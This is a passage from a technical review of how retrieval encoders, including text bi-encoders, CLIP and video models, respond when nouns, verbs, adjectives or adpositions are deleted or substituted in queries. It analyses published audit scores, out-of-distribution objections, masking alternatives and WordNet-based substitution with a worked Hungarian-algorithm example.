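A part-of-speech tagging program first labels each word in the caption with its grammatical class. The tester deletes either all the words with the chosen label or only one, closes the gaps and gives the shortened caption to the encoder. In a bi-encoder, the candidates' vectors stay the same, so only the query needs a new vector before the tester ranks the candidates again.

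The noun, adjective and adposition examples below come from Lymperaiou and Stamou. The verb example applies the same rule to their noun caption.

| Deleted words | Caption before | Caption after |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | two dogs on pavement moving toward each other | two on moving toward each other |
| Verbs | two dogs on pavement moving toward each other | two dogs on pavement toward each other |
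| Adjectives | a little girl in a pink dress | a girl in a dress |
| Adpositions | the boy in the blue shirt is swinging a baseball bat towards a ball | the boy the blue shirt is swinging a baseball bat a ball |

The caption about the girl is still ordinary English without its adjectives, but deleting the nouns from the caption about the dogs does much more damage and leaves barely a sentence.

The results also depend on the tagger's labels, which are sometimes wrong or debatable. In the full adposition caption, the audit's edit also deletes the "as" that begins a clause about a second boy, although "as" is a conjunction there. Another of the audit's edits, which replaces adjectives with other adjectives from the captions, turns a red bikini into a "skater bikini", probably because the tagger had labelled "skater" as an adjective somewhere in the data. Labels for participles can be debatable.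 For example, "pierced" in "pierced ears" comes from a verb but works as an adjective.

### Deletion scores for the 22 text encoders

The next table summarises the ACE values for text-to-text retrieval. The medians are calculated from the published scores. The last column converts the median for deleting all the words into a fall in R@1. This assumes that the test set had 8,000 captions, which is uncertain.

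| Part of speech | All deleted: range | Median | One deleted: range | Median | Estimated fall in R@1, all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 3.01 to 3.51 | 3.23 | 1.86 to 5.86 | 3.17 | 82% |
| Verbs | 1.56 to 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.47 to 2.17 | 1.88 | 19% |
| Adjectives | 1.40 to 2.10 | 1.74 | 1.45 to 2.20 | 1.78 | 14% |
| Adpositions | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.24 | 3% |

When all the words of one part of speech are deleted, nouns score highest and adpositions lowest for every encoder. Verbs and adjectives have similar scores, with verbs scoring higher for 18 of the 22 encoders.

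ACE understates the practical gap between nouns and verbs. Nouns score 1.7 times as high as verbs per deleted word, but a caption has 2.6 times as many nouns as verbs, so deleting all the nouns loses about 4.4 times as many first places as deleting all the verbs. The 4.4 ratio doesn't depend on the guess about 8,000 captions, because the number of captions cancels out.

Lymperaiou and Stamou conclude that the encoders can usually derive a sentence's meaning even when every word of one class is missing. The results for adpositions fit this conclusion, as do those for verbs and adjectives to a lesser extent, but the results for nouns do not if the estimate of 82% is even roughly right. They suggest that a missing noun is hard to infer because image captions mainly describe objects, and that mean pooling dilutes the influence of weaker words, but they did not test either explanation. They also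 warn that tolerance of missing words can be dangerous in fields such as medicine, where a search should distinguish "urgent surgery required" from "surgery required".

Tagging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between classes. If a tenth of the words deleted as adjectives were really nouns, the adjective score would be too high by about 0.15, based on the medians for one-word deletions. The gap between adjectives and nouns is about 1.4.

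The published tables may also contain a copying error. The encoders paraphrase-MiniLM-L12 and T5-gtr-base have identical deletion scores for verbs, adjectives and adpositions, whether the edit removes one word or all of them, but their noun scores differ. Two different encoders are unlikely to match on six scores to two decimal places, so the tables may contain only 21 distinct sets of results for these three classes. Leaving out the duplicate set would hardly change the medians.

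### One word or all of them

Captions contain about one verb and one adjective each, so deleting one such word is often the same edit as deleting all of them. Each encoder's scores for the two edits differ by at most 0.15 for verbs and 0.22 for adjectives. For nouns, nine encoders score higher for deleting one than for deleting all, and 13 score lower. The ceiling on ACE limits the score for deleting all nouns, so this split is weak evidence about how the encoders combine several nouns.

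When only one word of a class is deleted, nouns still come first for 21 of the 22 encoders. The exception is multi-qa-mpnet-base, one of the encoders trained on questions and answers. It scores 2.03 for a deleted noun, 2.17 for a verb and 2.20 for an adjective.

The choice of noun could matter too. In every example of a one-word deletion that Lymperaiou and Stamou give, the deleted word is the first of its part of speech in the caption. If they always chose the first noun, they mostly removed the subject of the sentence ("dogs") and left nouns from the background ("pavement"). The score for deleting one noun would then overstate the effect of deleting a typical noun.

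*TSDAE* (2021), a paper on training sentence encoders without labelled data, avoids this problem by trying every word. For a pair of matching sentences $a$ and $b$, the researchers deleted each word in turn and looked for the one whose removal lowered the cosine similarity most:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left[\cos(a,b) - \min\big(\cos(a \setminus w,\, b),\ \cos(a,\, b \setminus w)\big)\right]$$

Here $a \setminus w$ is sentence $a$ without the word $w$. The researchers recorded the part of speech of each winning word in four datasets of forum questions, tweets and scientific documents. Nouns were by far the most frequent winning words, even relative to how common they were, while prepositions and determiners (words such as "the") had little influence. They found no significant differences between encoders trained with and without labelled data.

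This is useful support for the audit because it comes from other kinds of text and uses neither R@1 nor ACE. But the count shows only which class most often has the largest effect, not how much larger that effect is. If deleting a noun lowers the similarity by 0.10 and deleting a verb lowers it by 0.09, only the noun is counted.

### CLIP in both directions

Lymperaiou and Stamou chart the CLIP results and describe how the edits rank by effect. Deleting adpositions has one of the weakest effects, whether the query is a caption used to retrieve a photograph or a photograph used to retrieve a caption. Deleting a single noun is among the stronger edits when the caption is the query. Deleting every verb in a caption, like other verb edits, seems to matter slightly more when the photograph is the query.

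They suggest from this that finding an image depends more on the names of objects, and that finding a caption is more sensitive to actions. The design can't establish this, because all the candidate captions lose their verbs when the photograph is the query, whereas the candidate photographs are unchanged when the caption is the query. Two captions that differed only in their verbs become identical, so CLIP can fail to choose the right one however well it recognises the action.

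### Deleting words from video queries

One might expect verbs to matter more for videos, which show actions. In *ICSVR*, Madasu and Lal (2023) tested this on 12 retrieval models. Five (Frozen-in-Time, MCQ, MILES, VIOLET and MVM) learned from large collections of videos with text. The other seven (TS2NET, CLIP4Clip, CLIP2Video, XCLIP, XPOOL, EMCL and DiCoSA) adapt CLIP to video.

Madasu and Lal used three standard datasets. MSRVTT has 10,000 videos, with 1,000 for testing, and MSVD has 1,970, with 670 for testing. Both have single-sentence captions. DiDeMo has about 10,000 videos, and Madasu and Lal joined the sentences about each one into a paragraph. They tested all 12 models on MSRVTT and ten on each of the other two datasets.

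They used the tagger in spaCy, a language-processing library, to sort each caption's words into three groups. Nouns, adjectives and adverbs counted as "objects and attributes", verbs as "actions", and all other words as "syntax". For the caption "a guy wearing a red shirt drives a car while talking", deleting the objects and attributes leaves "a wearing a drives a while talking", and deleting the syntax leaves "guy wearing red shirt drives car talking".

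The study uses ten kinds of edit, including replacements and changes of word order. The table shows R@1 in text-to-video retrieval for the three full deletions. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Models and dataset | Unedited | Verbs deleted | Objects and attributes deleted | Other words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip on MSRVTT | 43.4 | 37.0 | 9.7 | 35.3 |
| Average of 12 on MSRVTT | 38.7 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 30.5 |
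| Average of 10 on MSVD | 49.5 | 39.9 | 10.5 | 46.8 |
| Average of 10 on DiDeMo | 35.3 | 31.0 | 6.2 | 32.8 |

Deleting the objects and attributes is by far the most harmful edit on every dataset. It lowers VIOLET's R@1 on MSRVTT from 35.6 to 0.1, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 videos. On MSRVTT, 11 of the 12 models lose more from deleting the remaining words than from deleting verbs, but on MSVD and DiDeMo, deleting verbs does more harm on average.

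Madasu and Lal report a difference of 9% on those two datasets, but the published scores give average differences of 6.9 points on MSVD and 1.9 on DiDeMo. Much of the DiDeMo difference comes from CLIP4Clip, whose R@1 drops from 42.6 to 25.4 without verbs. No other model loses more than 6.1 points on DiDeMo.

#### Groups of unequal size

The three groups contain different numbers of words, and Madasu and Lal's scores don't correct for this. The audit's Flickr captions average about 4.2 nouns and adjectives combined and about 1.2 verbs. If MSRVTT captions have a similar mix, CLIP4Clip loses about 8 points for each noun or adjective deleted per caption (33.7 in total) and about 5 for each verb (6.4 in total). The ratio of the first loss to the second falls from more than 5 in total to about 1.5 per word. The 1.5 is rough because this division has the same weaknesses as ACE, but the contrast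 between objects and actions is clearly much smaller per word.

The grouping also hides differences within each group. The scores can't separate the effect of nouns from that of adjectives, and adverbs count as objects and attributes even when they describe how someone moves. The "syntax" group includes pronouns and numbers as well as articles and prepositions. Deleting "two" from "two women" removes a fact about the video, so the loss of about 8 points on MSRVTT isn't purely an effect of grammar. This may partly explain why the loss is larger than expected from the audit's results for adpositions.

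It is also not entirely clear what text the models received, because Madasu and Lal print three different versions of the example caption without its verbs. One leaves out "guy" too, and another contains an "is" that the original caption lacks.

#### Half of the objects

Madasu and Lal also tested deleting only half of the objects, which turned the example into "a wearing a red drives a car while talking". They report that R@1 fell by 30% on MSRVTT and 22% on MSVD. These are probably relative falls, because a loss of 30 points would leave the average model on MSRVTT only about 2 points above its score with no objects or attributes. A relative fall of 30% would take the average from 38.7 to about 27.

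Deleting the whole group lowered the same average by 83%. Deleting the other half of the objects, along with the adjectives and adverbs, therefore caused more of the loss than deleting the first half of the objects. When only half of the objects were deleted, the models could apparently still find many videos from the rest.

#### Comparing the models

Madasu and Lal also conclude that the CLIP-based models understand captions better than the models trained on video, partly because they lose more points when verbs are deleted. But the CLIP-based models also start with higher scores, so they can lose more points without losing a larger share of their score. On MSRVTT, deleting verbs removes on average 15% of the CLIP-based models' R@1 and 16% of the others'. On MSVD, it removes 24% and 14%. Of these two datasets, only MSVD therefore supports the conclusion.

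When a video is the query on MSRVTT, deleting the function words raises TS2NET's reported R@1 from 25.4 to 41.4, which is hard to believe. The same edit lowers the scores of the other six CLIP-based models by about 2 to 4 points, and on MSVD it lowers TS2NET's score from 51.2 to 48.6. Without function words, the other six models score between 39.7 and 43.1 on MSRVTT, so TS2NET's 41.4 looks normal and its unedited 25.4 looks too low. However, its MSRVTT scores after the other two deletions (21.2 and 4.3) are also low, which fits a starting point of 25.4. Either the figures come from different set-ups or at least one is a misprint.

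The DiDeMo table has a similar problem. VIOLET and MVM have identical scores in every column, so they may not be two independent results.

### Missing information or a broken sentence

Deleting nouns can leave a string such as "two on moving toward each other", which is unlike the ordinary sentences that encoders mostly learn from. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data in this way out-of-distribution. A model can behave erratically on them, and a researcher running a deletion test would then wrongly attribute that behaviour to the effect of nouns.

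The adposition results are evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Deleting adpositions produces plainly ungrammatical sentences such as "The boy the blue shirt is swinging a baseball bat a ball", yet the audit's encoders lose only around 3% of their first places on the estimate above. Bad grammar alone therefore has little effect on these models. But deleting three nouns changes a sentence more drastically than deleting one or two prepositions, and that disruption could still do damage of its own.

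*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines the objection in detail for text classifiers. Hooker and others had raised an earlier version, arguing that testers can't tell whether performance falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model the cause is not in doubt, because the tester changed the input and the change altered the prediction.

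They see a different problem. People expect a word's measured importance to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model has learned nothing relevant to inputs unlike anything in training, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask marker produces an input that never occurred in training, yet the measured importance of every word depends on the classifier's prediction for that marker.

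To test a solution, they trained classifiers on the usual examples and on copies with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points.

The extra training also changed the importance scores. In one test, the researchers searched for the words whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence in its answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing these words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary classifiers and by 31.6 points in those with the extra training, the largest gap among the datasets. This suggests that much of a deletion effect can disappear once a model has been trained on text with missing words, although the extra training may also have led the classifiers to rely on other evidence.

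#### Retraining after deletion by part of speech

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, made a similar comparison with parts of speech. They studied language models, which predict the next word from the preceding text. For each kind of deletion they trained a new model from scratch on Wikipedia articles, with 512 tokens of earlier context edited in that way and the most recent text left intact. They then calculated what share of the useful information the deletion removed:

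$$\frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

$L$ is the average prediction error of a model trained with edited, full or no earlier context. A value of 0 means the deletion removed no useful information, and 1 means it removed all the useful information in the earlier context.

O'Connor and Andreas found that deleting everything except nouns from a passage removed only 20% of the useful information for predicting the next 256 tokens. Keeping verbs too reduced the loss to 13%. For the 256 tokens after those, a model trained only on content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted slightly better than one trained on the full text. The researchers think the shorter context made the model less prone to memorising its training data.

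They then repeated several of the deletions on a model trained on normal text, which is the kind of model the retrieval tests use. This time the deletions by part of speech had a large effect, including some that had removed no useful information in the first experiment. The unfamiliar form of the text had evidently affected the model.

This is the clearest evidence that damage can produce much of a part-of-speech effect. Damage may account for a different share of the effect in a sentence encoder, because the language models had to predict exact words from long, heavily edited passages, while an encoder only has to place one caption nearer to its match than to the other candidates. A test that retrains the model also measures how useful nouns could be to a model of that type, whereas an auditor wants to know how much an existing model depends on them.

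#### Evidence from encoders that tolerate missing words

*TSDAE* offers a more direct check. Its encoder is trained on sentences with words removed, while two of the methods it is compared with, SimCSE and Contrastive Tension, train on intact sentences. If nouns ranked first mainly because encoders react to damaged input, their lead should be smaller for the TSDAE encoder, but *TSDAE* found much the same pattern for all of these encoders. The check covers only single deletions, which leave most of the sentence in place.

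*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) leaves the sentences intact and calculates how much each pair of words, one from each sentence, contributes to the similarity score. A Siamese encoder is a bi-encoder that uses the same network for both texts. The method tracks how the score changes as the inputs move gradually from an uninformative baseline to the real sentences, and the contributions add up to the model's prediction. In a pilot study, sentence encoders relied mainly on nouns and verbs, and a few word pairs could dominate a score, but accurate predictions needed most of the words and parts of speech.

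The agreement about nouns makes it less likely that their high deletion scores are only a result of damage. The prominence of verbs fits the audit less well, because its encoders scored much lower for deleted verbs than for deleted nouns.

### Masks and fillers instead of gaps

A tester can also remove a word's information without deleting the word. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods by applying each to the same randomly chosen words.

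| Method | What happens to the removed word |
|---|---|
| Cutting out | It disappears and the text becomes shorter |
| Mask marker | A special token takes its place |
| Attention mask | It keeps its position, but the network ignores it when processing the other words |
| Zero vector | Its input vector becomes a row of zeros |
| Plausible fillers | A language model proposes words for the gap, and the tester averages the predictions over them |

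Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from texts in two classification datasets and ran BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the results. Of the removal methods, the mask marker and the attention mask preserved accuracy best. On film-review sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with tokens cut out than with the attention mask, and BERT's was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask marker. Since every method removed the same words, they attribute these gaps to how unnatural the inputs were.

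Plausible fillers did worst, often by more than 10 points, although they produce the most natural text. This may be because a filler adds information as well as repairing the sentence. A language model might complete "two ___ on ___ moving toward each other" with "cars" and "ice", which is good English but describes the wrong scene. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, and a test with fillers partly measures the effect of false words.

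Later work on language models mostly keeps the text's length unchanged. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses an attention mask instead of deleting words, because deletion shifts all the later words and requires tokenizing the text again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for the common practice of replacing deleted words with a neutral token.

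*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) masks the words that seem most important, starting with the top 10%, and uses a second language model to replace them with words that change the first model's prediction. This keeps the text fluent, but the replacements deliberately supply contrary information, so the method can't show what happens when information is merely absent.

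Even when placeholders replace the deleted words, the effect may not grow steadily with the number of deletions. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives in film reviews with placeholder tokens. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 54% at a deletion rate of 1%, but fell less at rates of 5% to 15%. A second network had selected the altered reviews most likely to fool the classifier, so these figures describe unusually harmful deletions rather than the average effect of deleting a part of speech.

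For sentence encoders, the attention mask is probably the most practical alternative to deletion. If the encoder uses mean pooling, the tester would also have to leave the masked words out of the average, or their vectors would still enter the sentence vector. A mask marker suits encoders built on BERT, which was originally trained with such markers, but not CLIP, whose text encoder was not. Both methods require access to the model's inner workings or vocabulary, which an auditor who can only submit text doesn't have. A caption usually remains grammatical without its adjectives, so the objection about broken sentences applies least to adjective deletion scores.

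## Substituting words: opposites, broader and narrower terms, and distant matches

Substitution replaces a word with another of the same part of speech. Unlike deletion, which only removes information from a query, it also adds information, usually false. Substitution keeps most of the grammar intact, which weakens the objection that the model is only reacting to a broken sentence. But the result depends heavily on the tester's choice of substitute.

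### Kinds of substitute

Lymperaiou and Stamou replaced words with opposites (antonyms), broader terms (hypernyms, such as "canine" for "dog"), narrower terms (hyponyms, such as "basenji", a breed of dog) and words as distant in meaning as possible. They also tested colours and sizes separately from other adjectives. The table shows some of their edits.

| Kind of substitute | Original words | Edited words |
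|---|---|---|
| Antonym | young people, crowded beach | old people, uncrowded beach |
| Opposite size | a little girl | a big girl |
| Distant colour from the captions | black dog, green toy | tan dog, brown toy |
| Distant colour from a software colour list | black dog, green toy | wheat dog, hotpink toy |
| Hypernym | two dogs on pavement | two canine on paved surface |
| Hyponym | two dogs on pavement | two basenji on curbside |
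| Most distant noun | two dogs on pavement | two tables on practice |

Replacing a word with its antonym keeps the caption's topic but reverses one property. A hypernym usually leaves the caption true but vaguer, while a hyponym adds a detail that may be false. Replacing a noun with the most distant one nearly always makes the caption false. For adpositions, Lymperaiou and Stamou chose random replacements because there is no standard measure of how similar two prepositions are.

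### WordNet and path similarity

Most of these substitutes come from WordNet, the lexical database that the 2022 study used for antonyms. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one for each meaning. "Is a" links connect these sets, so a program can follow a link up to find a broader term (a hypernym) or down to find a narrower one (a hyponym). In an example from *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023), alligators and crocodiles are close together because both are crocodilians.

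Path similarity turns this closeness into a number. If the shortest route between two meanings has $d$ links, the usual formula is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

The route from "alligator" to "crocodile" goes up one link and down another, so their similarity is 1/3. Similarity is 0.077 for meanings 12 links apart and 0.063 for meanings 15 links apart. The measure therefore separates close words well but hardly distinguishes distant ones, and a noun can have many substitutes that are almost equally distant.

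*Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (2024) notes that similarity measures based on WordNet's hierarchy work best for nouns. WordNet arranges adjectives mainly around pairs of opposites, so two adjectives may have no "is a" route between them. Lymperaiou and Stamou still use WordNet to choose distant adjectives, but don't explain how they handle missing routes.

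### Matching words to distant substitutes

If a program chose the most distant substitute for each word separately, one unusual word might replace many others. Lymperaiou and Stamou therefore choose all the substitutes together. They list the words of one part of speech as sources and a copy of the same list as targets. Each possible pair of a source $s$ and a target $t$ has a weight $w_{st}$, which is the similarity of the two words. The program then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total weight:

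$$\min \sum_{s,t} w_{st}\,x_{st}$$

$$\sum_{t} x_{st} = 1 \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s} x_{st} \leq 1 \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $x_{st}$ is 1 if $t$ replaces $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The equality constraint gives every source exactly one substitute, and the other stops a target from replacing more than one source. A word's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, so the program normally doesn't pair a word with itself.

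Mathematicians call this a minimum-weight bipartite matching. Ten sources and ten targets allow 3,628,800 complete matchings, so checking them all is impractical for a real vocabulary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one much faster. It relies on the fact that every complete matching uses exactly one number from each row and each column of the weight table. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column therefore lowers every total equally and doesn't change which matching is best.

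The small example below uses different words as sources (rows) and targets (columns), with invented similarities.

| | lamp | wolf | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| bench | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

1. Subtract the smallest number in each row from the whole row. This leaves 0, 0.40 and 0.10 for "dog", 0, 0.20 and 0.15 for "cat", and 0.10, 0 and 0 for "bench".
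2. Do the same for each column. Every column already contains a zero, so nothing changes.
3. Look for three zeros in different rows and columns. There aren't any, because the only zeros for "dog" and "cat" are both under "lamp".
4. Cross out all the zeros with as few lines as possible. Two lines are enough, one through the "lamp" column and one through the "bench" row.
5. Find the smallest number that isn't crossed out, which is 0.10 for "dog" and "river". Subtract it from every number that isn't crossed out, and add it where the two lines meet, at "bench" and "lamp".

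The table now looks like this:

| | lamp | wolf | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| bench | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The only zero for "cat" is under "lamp", so "cat" takes "lamp", "dog" takes "river" and "bench" takes "wolf". In the original table, these pairs add up to 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.50, the lowest possible total. If "dog" had taken "lamp", its most distant target, the best total would have been 0.55. The optimal matching therefore doesn't always give each word its most distant substitute.

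The method changes how familiar the words are as well as what they mean. Because the two lists in the audit are the same, every word replaces exactly one other word. The matching ignores frequency, and most of the distinct words in any collection of text are rare, so a common noun such as "dog" will usually get a rarer substitute.

### Substitution scores for the 22 text encoders

The next table gives the ACE values for text-to-text retrieval, with medians calculated from the published scores. For distant verbs, Lymperaiou and Stamou ran one version that ignored grammatical form and one that replaced each verb with another in the same form, such as a past participle with a past participle.

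| Edit | All words: range | Median | One word: range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns: distant | 2.68 to 3.52 | 2.93 | 1.91 to 6.49 | 3.51 |
| Nouns: hypernym | 2.29 to 3.14 | 2.50 | | |
| Nouns: hyponym | 2.29 to 3.62 | 2.83 | | |
| Verbs: distant, any form | 0.28 to 12.43 | 3.35 | 0.10 to 4.49 | 0.99 |
| Verbs: distant, same form | 2.35 to 7.92 | 4.23 | | |
| Verbs: hypernym | 0.17 to 4.33 | 1.44 | | |
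| Verbs: hyponym | 0.76 to 17.40 | 5.48 | | |
| Verbs: antonym | 1.34 to 3.82 | 2.37 | 1.35 to 4.09 | 2.41 |
| Adjectives: distant | 1.77 to 2.92 | 2.28 | 1.63 to 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Adjectives: antonym | 1.32 to 7.64 | 2.99 | 0.39 to 6.66 | 2.12 |
| Colours from the captions | 2.45 to 4.62 | 3.14 | 2.92 to 5.84 | 3.69 |
| Opposite sizes | 0.42 to 1.76 | 1.22 | | |
| Adpositions: random | 0.07 to 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.63 | 0.29 |

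Adpositions again have the lowest scores, close to their median of 0.25 for deletion. Replacing an adposition affects these encoders about as little as deleting one.

#### Nouns

For 21 of the 22 encoders, replacing all the nouns with distant ones gives a lower score than deleting them. This fits the expectation that a false noun would do more harm than a missing one. But deleting the nouns also breaks the form of the sentence, which replacement preserves, as in "two tables on practice moving toward each other", so this damage may account for some of the deletion effect.

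The results were reversed when the audit changed only singular nouns and left plural nouns in place. The median was 4.21 for distant substitutes and 3.23 for deletions. If the two edits changed the same number of words, a false noun seems to do more harm than a missing one when some true nouns remain in the caption.

Lymperaiou and Stamou infer that the encoders rely less on plurals, because distant substitutes score 4.21 for singular nouns and only 2.93 for all nouns. The ceiling on ACE is a simpler explanation, since editing fewer words allows a higher score. The deletion scores also show no such gap, with a median of 3.23 both for singular nouns and for all nouns.

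Replacing nouns with hypernyms can keep a caption true. "Two canine on paved surface" still describes a photograph of two dogs on pavement. Yet hypernyms score 2.50, which is 85% of the score for nouns with an unrelated meaning. Saturation probably shrinks this difference, because both edits remove a large share of first places. Even so, much of the noun effect seems to come from losing the usual word for an object, whether or not the new word is accurate.

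#### Verbs

The encoders' scores vary much more when verbs are replaced with distant ones than when verbs are deleted. Scores for deleting all verbs range only from 1.56 to 2.15, but scores for distant verbs range from 0.28 (multi-qa-mpnet-base) to 12.43 (nq-distilbert, the encoder trained on Google searches). Training data can't fully explain this variation, because the other two encoders trained on the same questions and answers as multi-qa-mpnet-base score 4.92 and 4.83 for distant verbs.

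Part of the disagreement comes from the grammatical form of the substitutes. When the substitute has the same form as the original verb, the scores span a narrower range, from 2.35 to 7.92. The score rises for 17 encoders and falls for five, the same five that scored highest when form was ignored. Their high scores may have reflected ungrammatical verbs as well as false ones.

Hyponyms (narrower terms) have the largest effect of any verb edit. Fourteen encoders score between 4 and 8, and the highest score is 17.4. Hypernyms (broader terms) have a much smaller effect, with 15 encoders scoring between 1 and 2. Lymperaiou and Stamou conclude that an over-specific verb disrupts the meaning of a sentence more than the most dissimilar verb does. That would be strange if the score measured only distance in meaning, because strolling is closer to walking than almost any other action. Word rarity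 is a plausible alternative explanation, since WordNet's narrower terms for "walk" include rare words such as "somnambulate".

A high ACE here also doesn't mean that the typical encoder fails. If every encoder received the same edited captions, the score of 17.4 means losing at most all first places, so the median score of 5.48 means losing at most 31% of them.

The same four encoders have the highest scores for verb hyponyms, verb hypernyms and adjective antonyms: nq-distilbert, the multilingual model in the paraphrase family, and the two RoBERTa models trained on the STS similarity benchmark. Their scores are often two or three times the median. These encoders may be unusually sensitive to these edits, or the edited captions or word counts may have differed when the auditors tested them. The published tables don't show which explanation is correct.

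#### One word or all of them

Whether nouns or verbs score higher depends on how many words the edit replaces. When it replaces all words with distant ones, verbs score 3.35 and nouns 2.93. When it replaces one word per caption, nouns score 3.51 and verbs 0.99, and nouns score higher than verbs for every encoder.

The one-word figures are usually a fairer comparison, but the drop for verbs is suspicious. Captions have so few verbs that replacing one should have much the same effect as replacing all of them, as was the case for deletion. Lymperaiou and Stamou take the low one-word score to mean that a single wrong verb isn't enough to disturb the ranking.

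Their examples for other parts of speech suggest that the two versions also use different substitutes. "Dogs" becomes "tables" when they replace all the nouns but "teens" when they replace one. "Young" becomes "rundown" in one version and "irish" in the other. The single-noun edit describes two teens moving toward each other on pavement, a much more ordinary scene than the all-noun edit's two tables moving toward each other on practice. The audit includes no examples of edited verbs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the choice of words.

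#### Colours in text and images

Colour edits have some of the strongest effects on CLIP, whether the query is a caption or a photograph. Lymperaiou and Stamou find that colour edits have weaker effects on the text encoders, and suggest that text alone can't make up for the missing visual information. It is reasonable for CLIP to depend on colours, since they distinguish otherwise similar photographs.

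The contrast may be smaller than it looks. When only one word changes, the text encoders' median is 3.69 for a colour and 3.51 for a distant noun, so a wrong colour affects them about as much as a wrong noun. The candidates also contain different information. A photograph of a black dog always shows its colour, but the four other captions may just say "dog", and then a false colour in the query doesn't contradict them. A text encoder could therefore seem less sensitive to colour even if it processed colour words perfectly.

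### Flawed edits

A substitution can fail as a test in several ways, and the audit's examples show most of them. First, the edited caption may still be true. The two dogs in the photograph might be basenjis, and "a big girl" doesn't clearly contradict "a little girl", since "little" often means "young" when it describes a child. If the edited caption fits the photograph, a model that still ranks it first has made no mistake.

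The substitute may also be odd or ungrammatical. WordNet supplies the singular "canine" after "two", and the colour list has "hotpink" as one word. In "two rundown people", the substitute "rundown" normally describes buildings. A drop in R@1 after such an edit could be due to the unfamiliar text.

The tokenizer often splits a rare word into several pieces. With mean pooling, a replacement made of three pieces contributes three vectors to the average, so it can have more influence than the common word it replaced. The effect of the substitution then depends partly on the replacement's spelling and the tokenizer's vocabulary.

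The colour results are some evidence that odd words don't explain the whole effect. The audit replaced colours once with unusual names from the software list, such as "hotpink", and once with colour words from the captions. If oddness caused most of the effect, the unusual names should score higher, but the caption colours score higher for 18 of the 22 encoders, with a median of 3.14 against 2.96. The two versions also introduce different colours, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the encoders respond to the colour itself.

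For verb hyponyms, there's no such pair of results to compare. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) shows how a tester could create one by pairing each false replacement ("white" to "orange") with a synonym ("white" to "ivory").

### Unequal changes in meaning

Even when all the edits are valid, comparing parts of speech assumes that the edits change the meaning by similar amounts. Changing "dogs" to "tables" replaces the main subject with something unrelated, while changing "crowded" to "uncrowded" only changes how many people are on the beach. If the first edit lowers R@1 more, that may be because it changes the meaning more, so the result wouldn't show that the model gives more weight to nouns in general.

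Choosing the most distant word of each class doesn't make substitutions comparable across classes. Opposites such as "young" and "old" differ in only one property, although Lymperaiou and Stamou describe an antonym as the most dissimilar word of the same class. WordNet distances for nouns and verbs also aren't on a common scale, because they come from separate hierarchies of different depths.

A tester could measure how similar each word is to its substitute, then compare parts of speech using only edits of similar size. The measure must work equally well for every part of speech. It should also come from outside the model under test, because a model that is insensitive to verbs would score every verb edit as small.

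### Replacements and negation in video queries

Madasu and Lal replaced words in video captions at random instead of looking for distant matches. A caption about a man driving a car became "a guy removing a red shirt flying a car while sleeping" when they replaced the verbs, and "a surf wearing a red mars drives a channel while talking" when they replaced the objects.

Replacing the objects lowered R@1 about as much as deleting all the objects and attributes. Replacing the verbs lowered R@1 by an average of only 6.8% on MSRVTT and 7.5% on MSVD. Madasu and Lal conclude that the models still find the right video from the objects when the action is wrong.

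They don't say whether these percentages are points of R@1 or shares of the original score. If the percentages are points, a false verb lowers R@1 by one point more than a missing verb on MSRVTT and by about two points less on MSVD. If they are shares, the losses are only about 2.6 and 3.7 points, well below those from deleting the verb. Either way, a false verb does little or no more harm than a missing one. This is closer to the audit's results for replacing one verb with a distant one than to its results for replacing all of them.

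Replacing all the objects also did more harm than deleting half of them. Madasu and Lal take this to mean that a few true objects are more useful than a complete caption with false ones. But the two tests differ in the number of objects changed as well as the type of change, so replacing half the objects would have been a better comparison.

The same study added "not" before every verb, as in "a guy not wearing a red shirt not drives a car while not talking". R@1 stayed close to its value for the original captions. The original video still counted as correct, so a model that understood negation should have ranked it first much less often.

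A newer example suggests that the problem persists in CLIP. In *Negation Matters Training Free Negation Aware Image Retrieval*, Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026) searched for "An image of a dog not on a beach", and all five of CLIP's top results showed a beach or sand. With their own method, which needs no further training, none of the top five showed a beach. This is a single illustrative query, but it is ordinary English, so the error is harder to blame on bad grammar.

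### SVO-Probes: changing the image instead of the sentence

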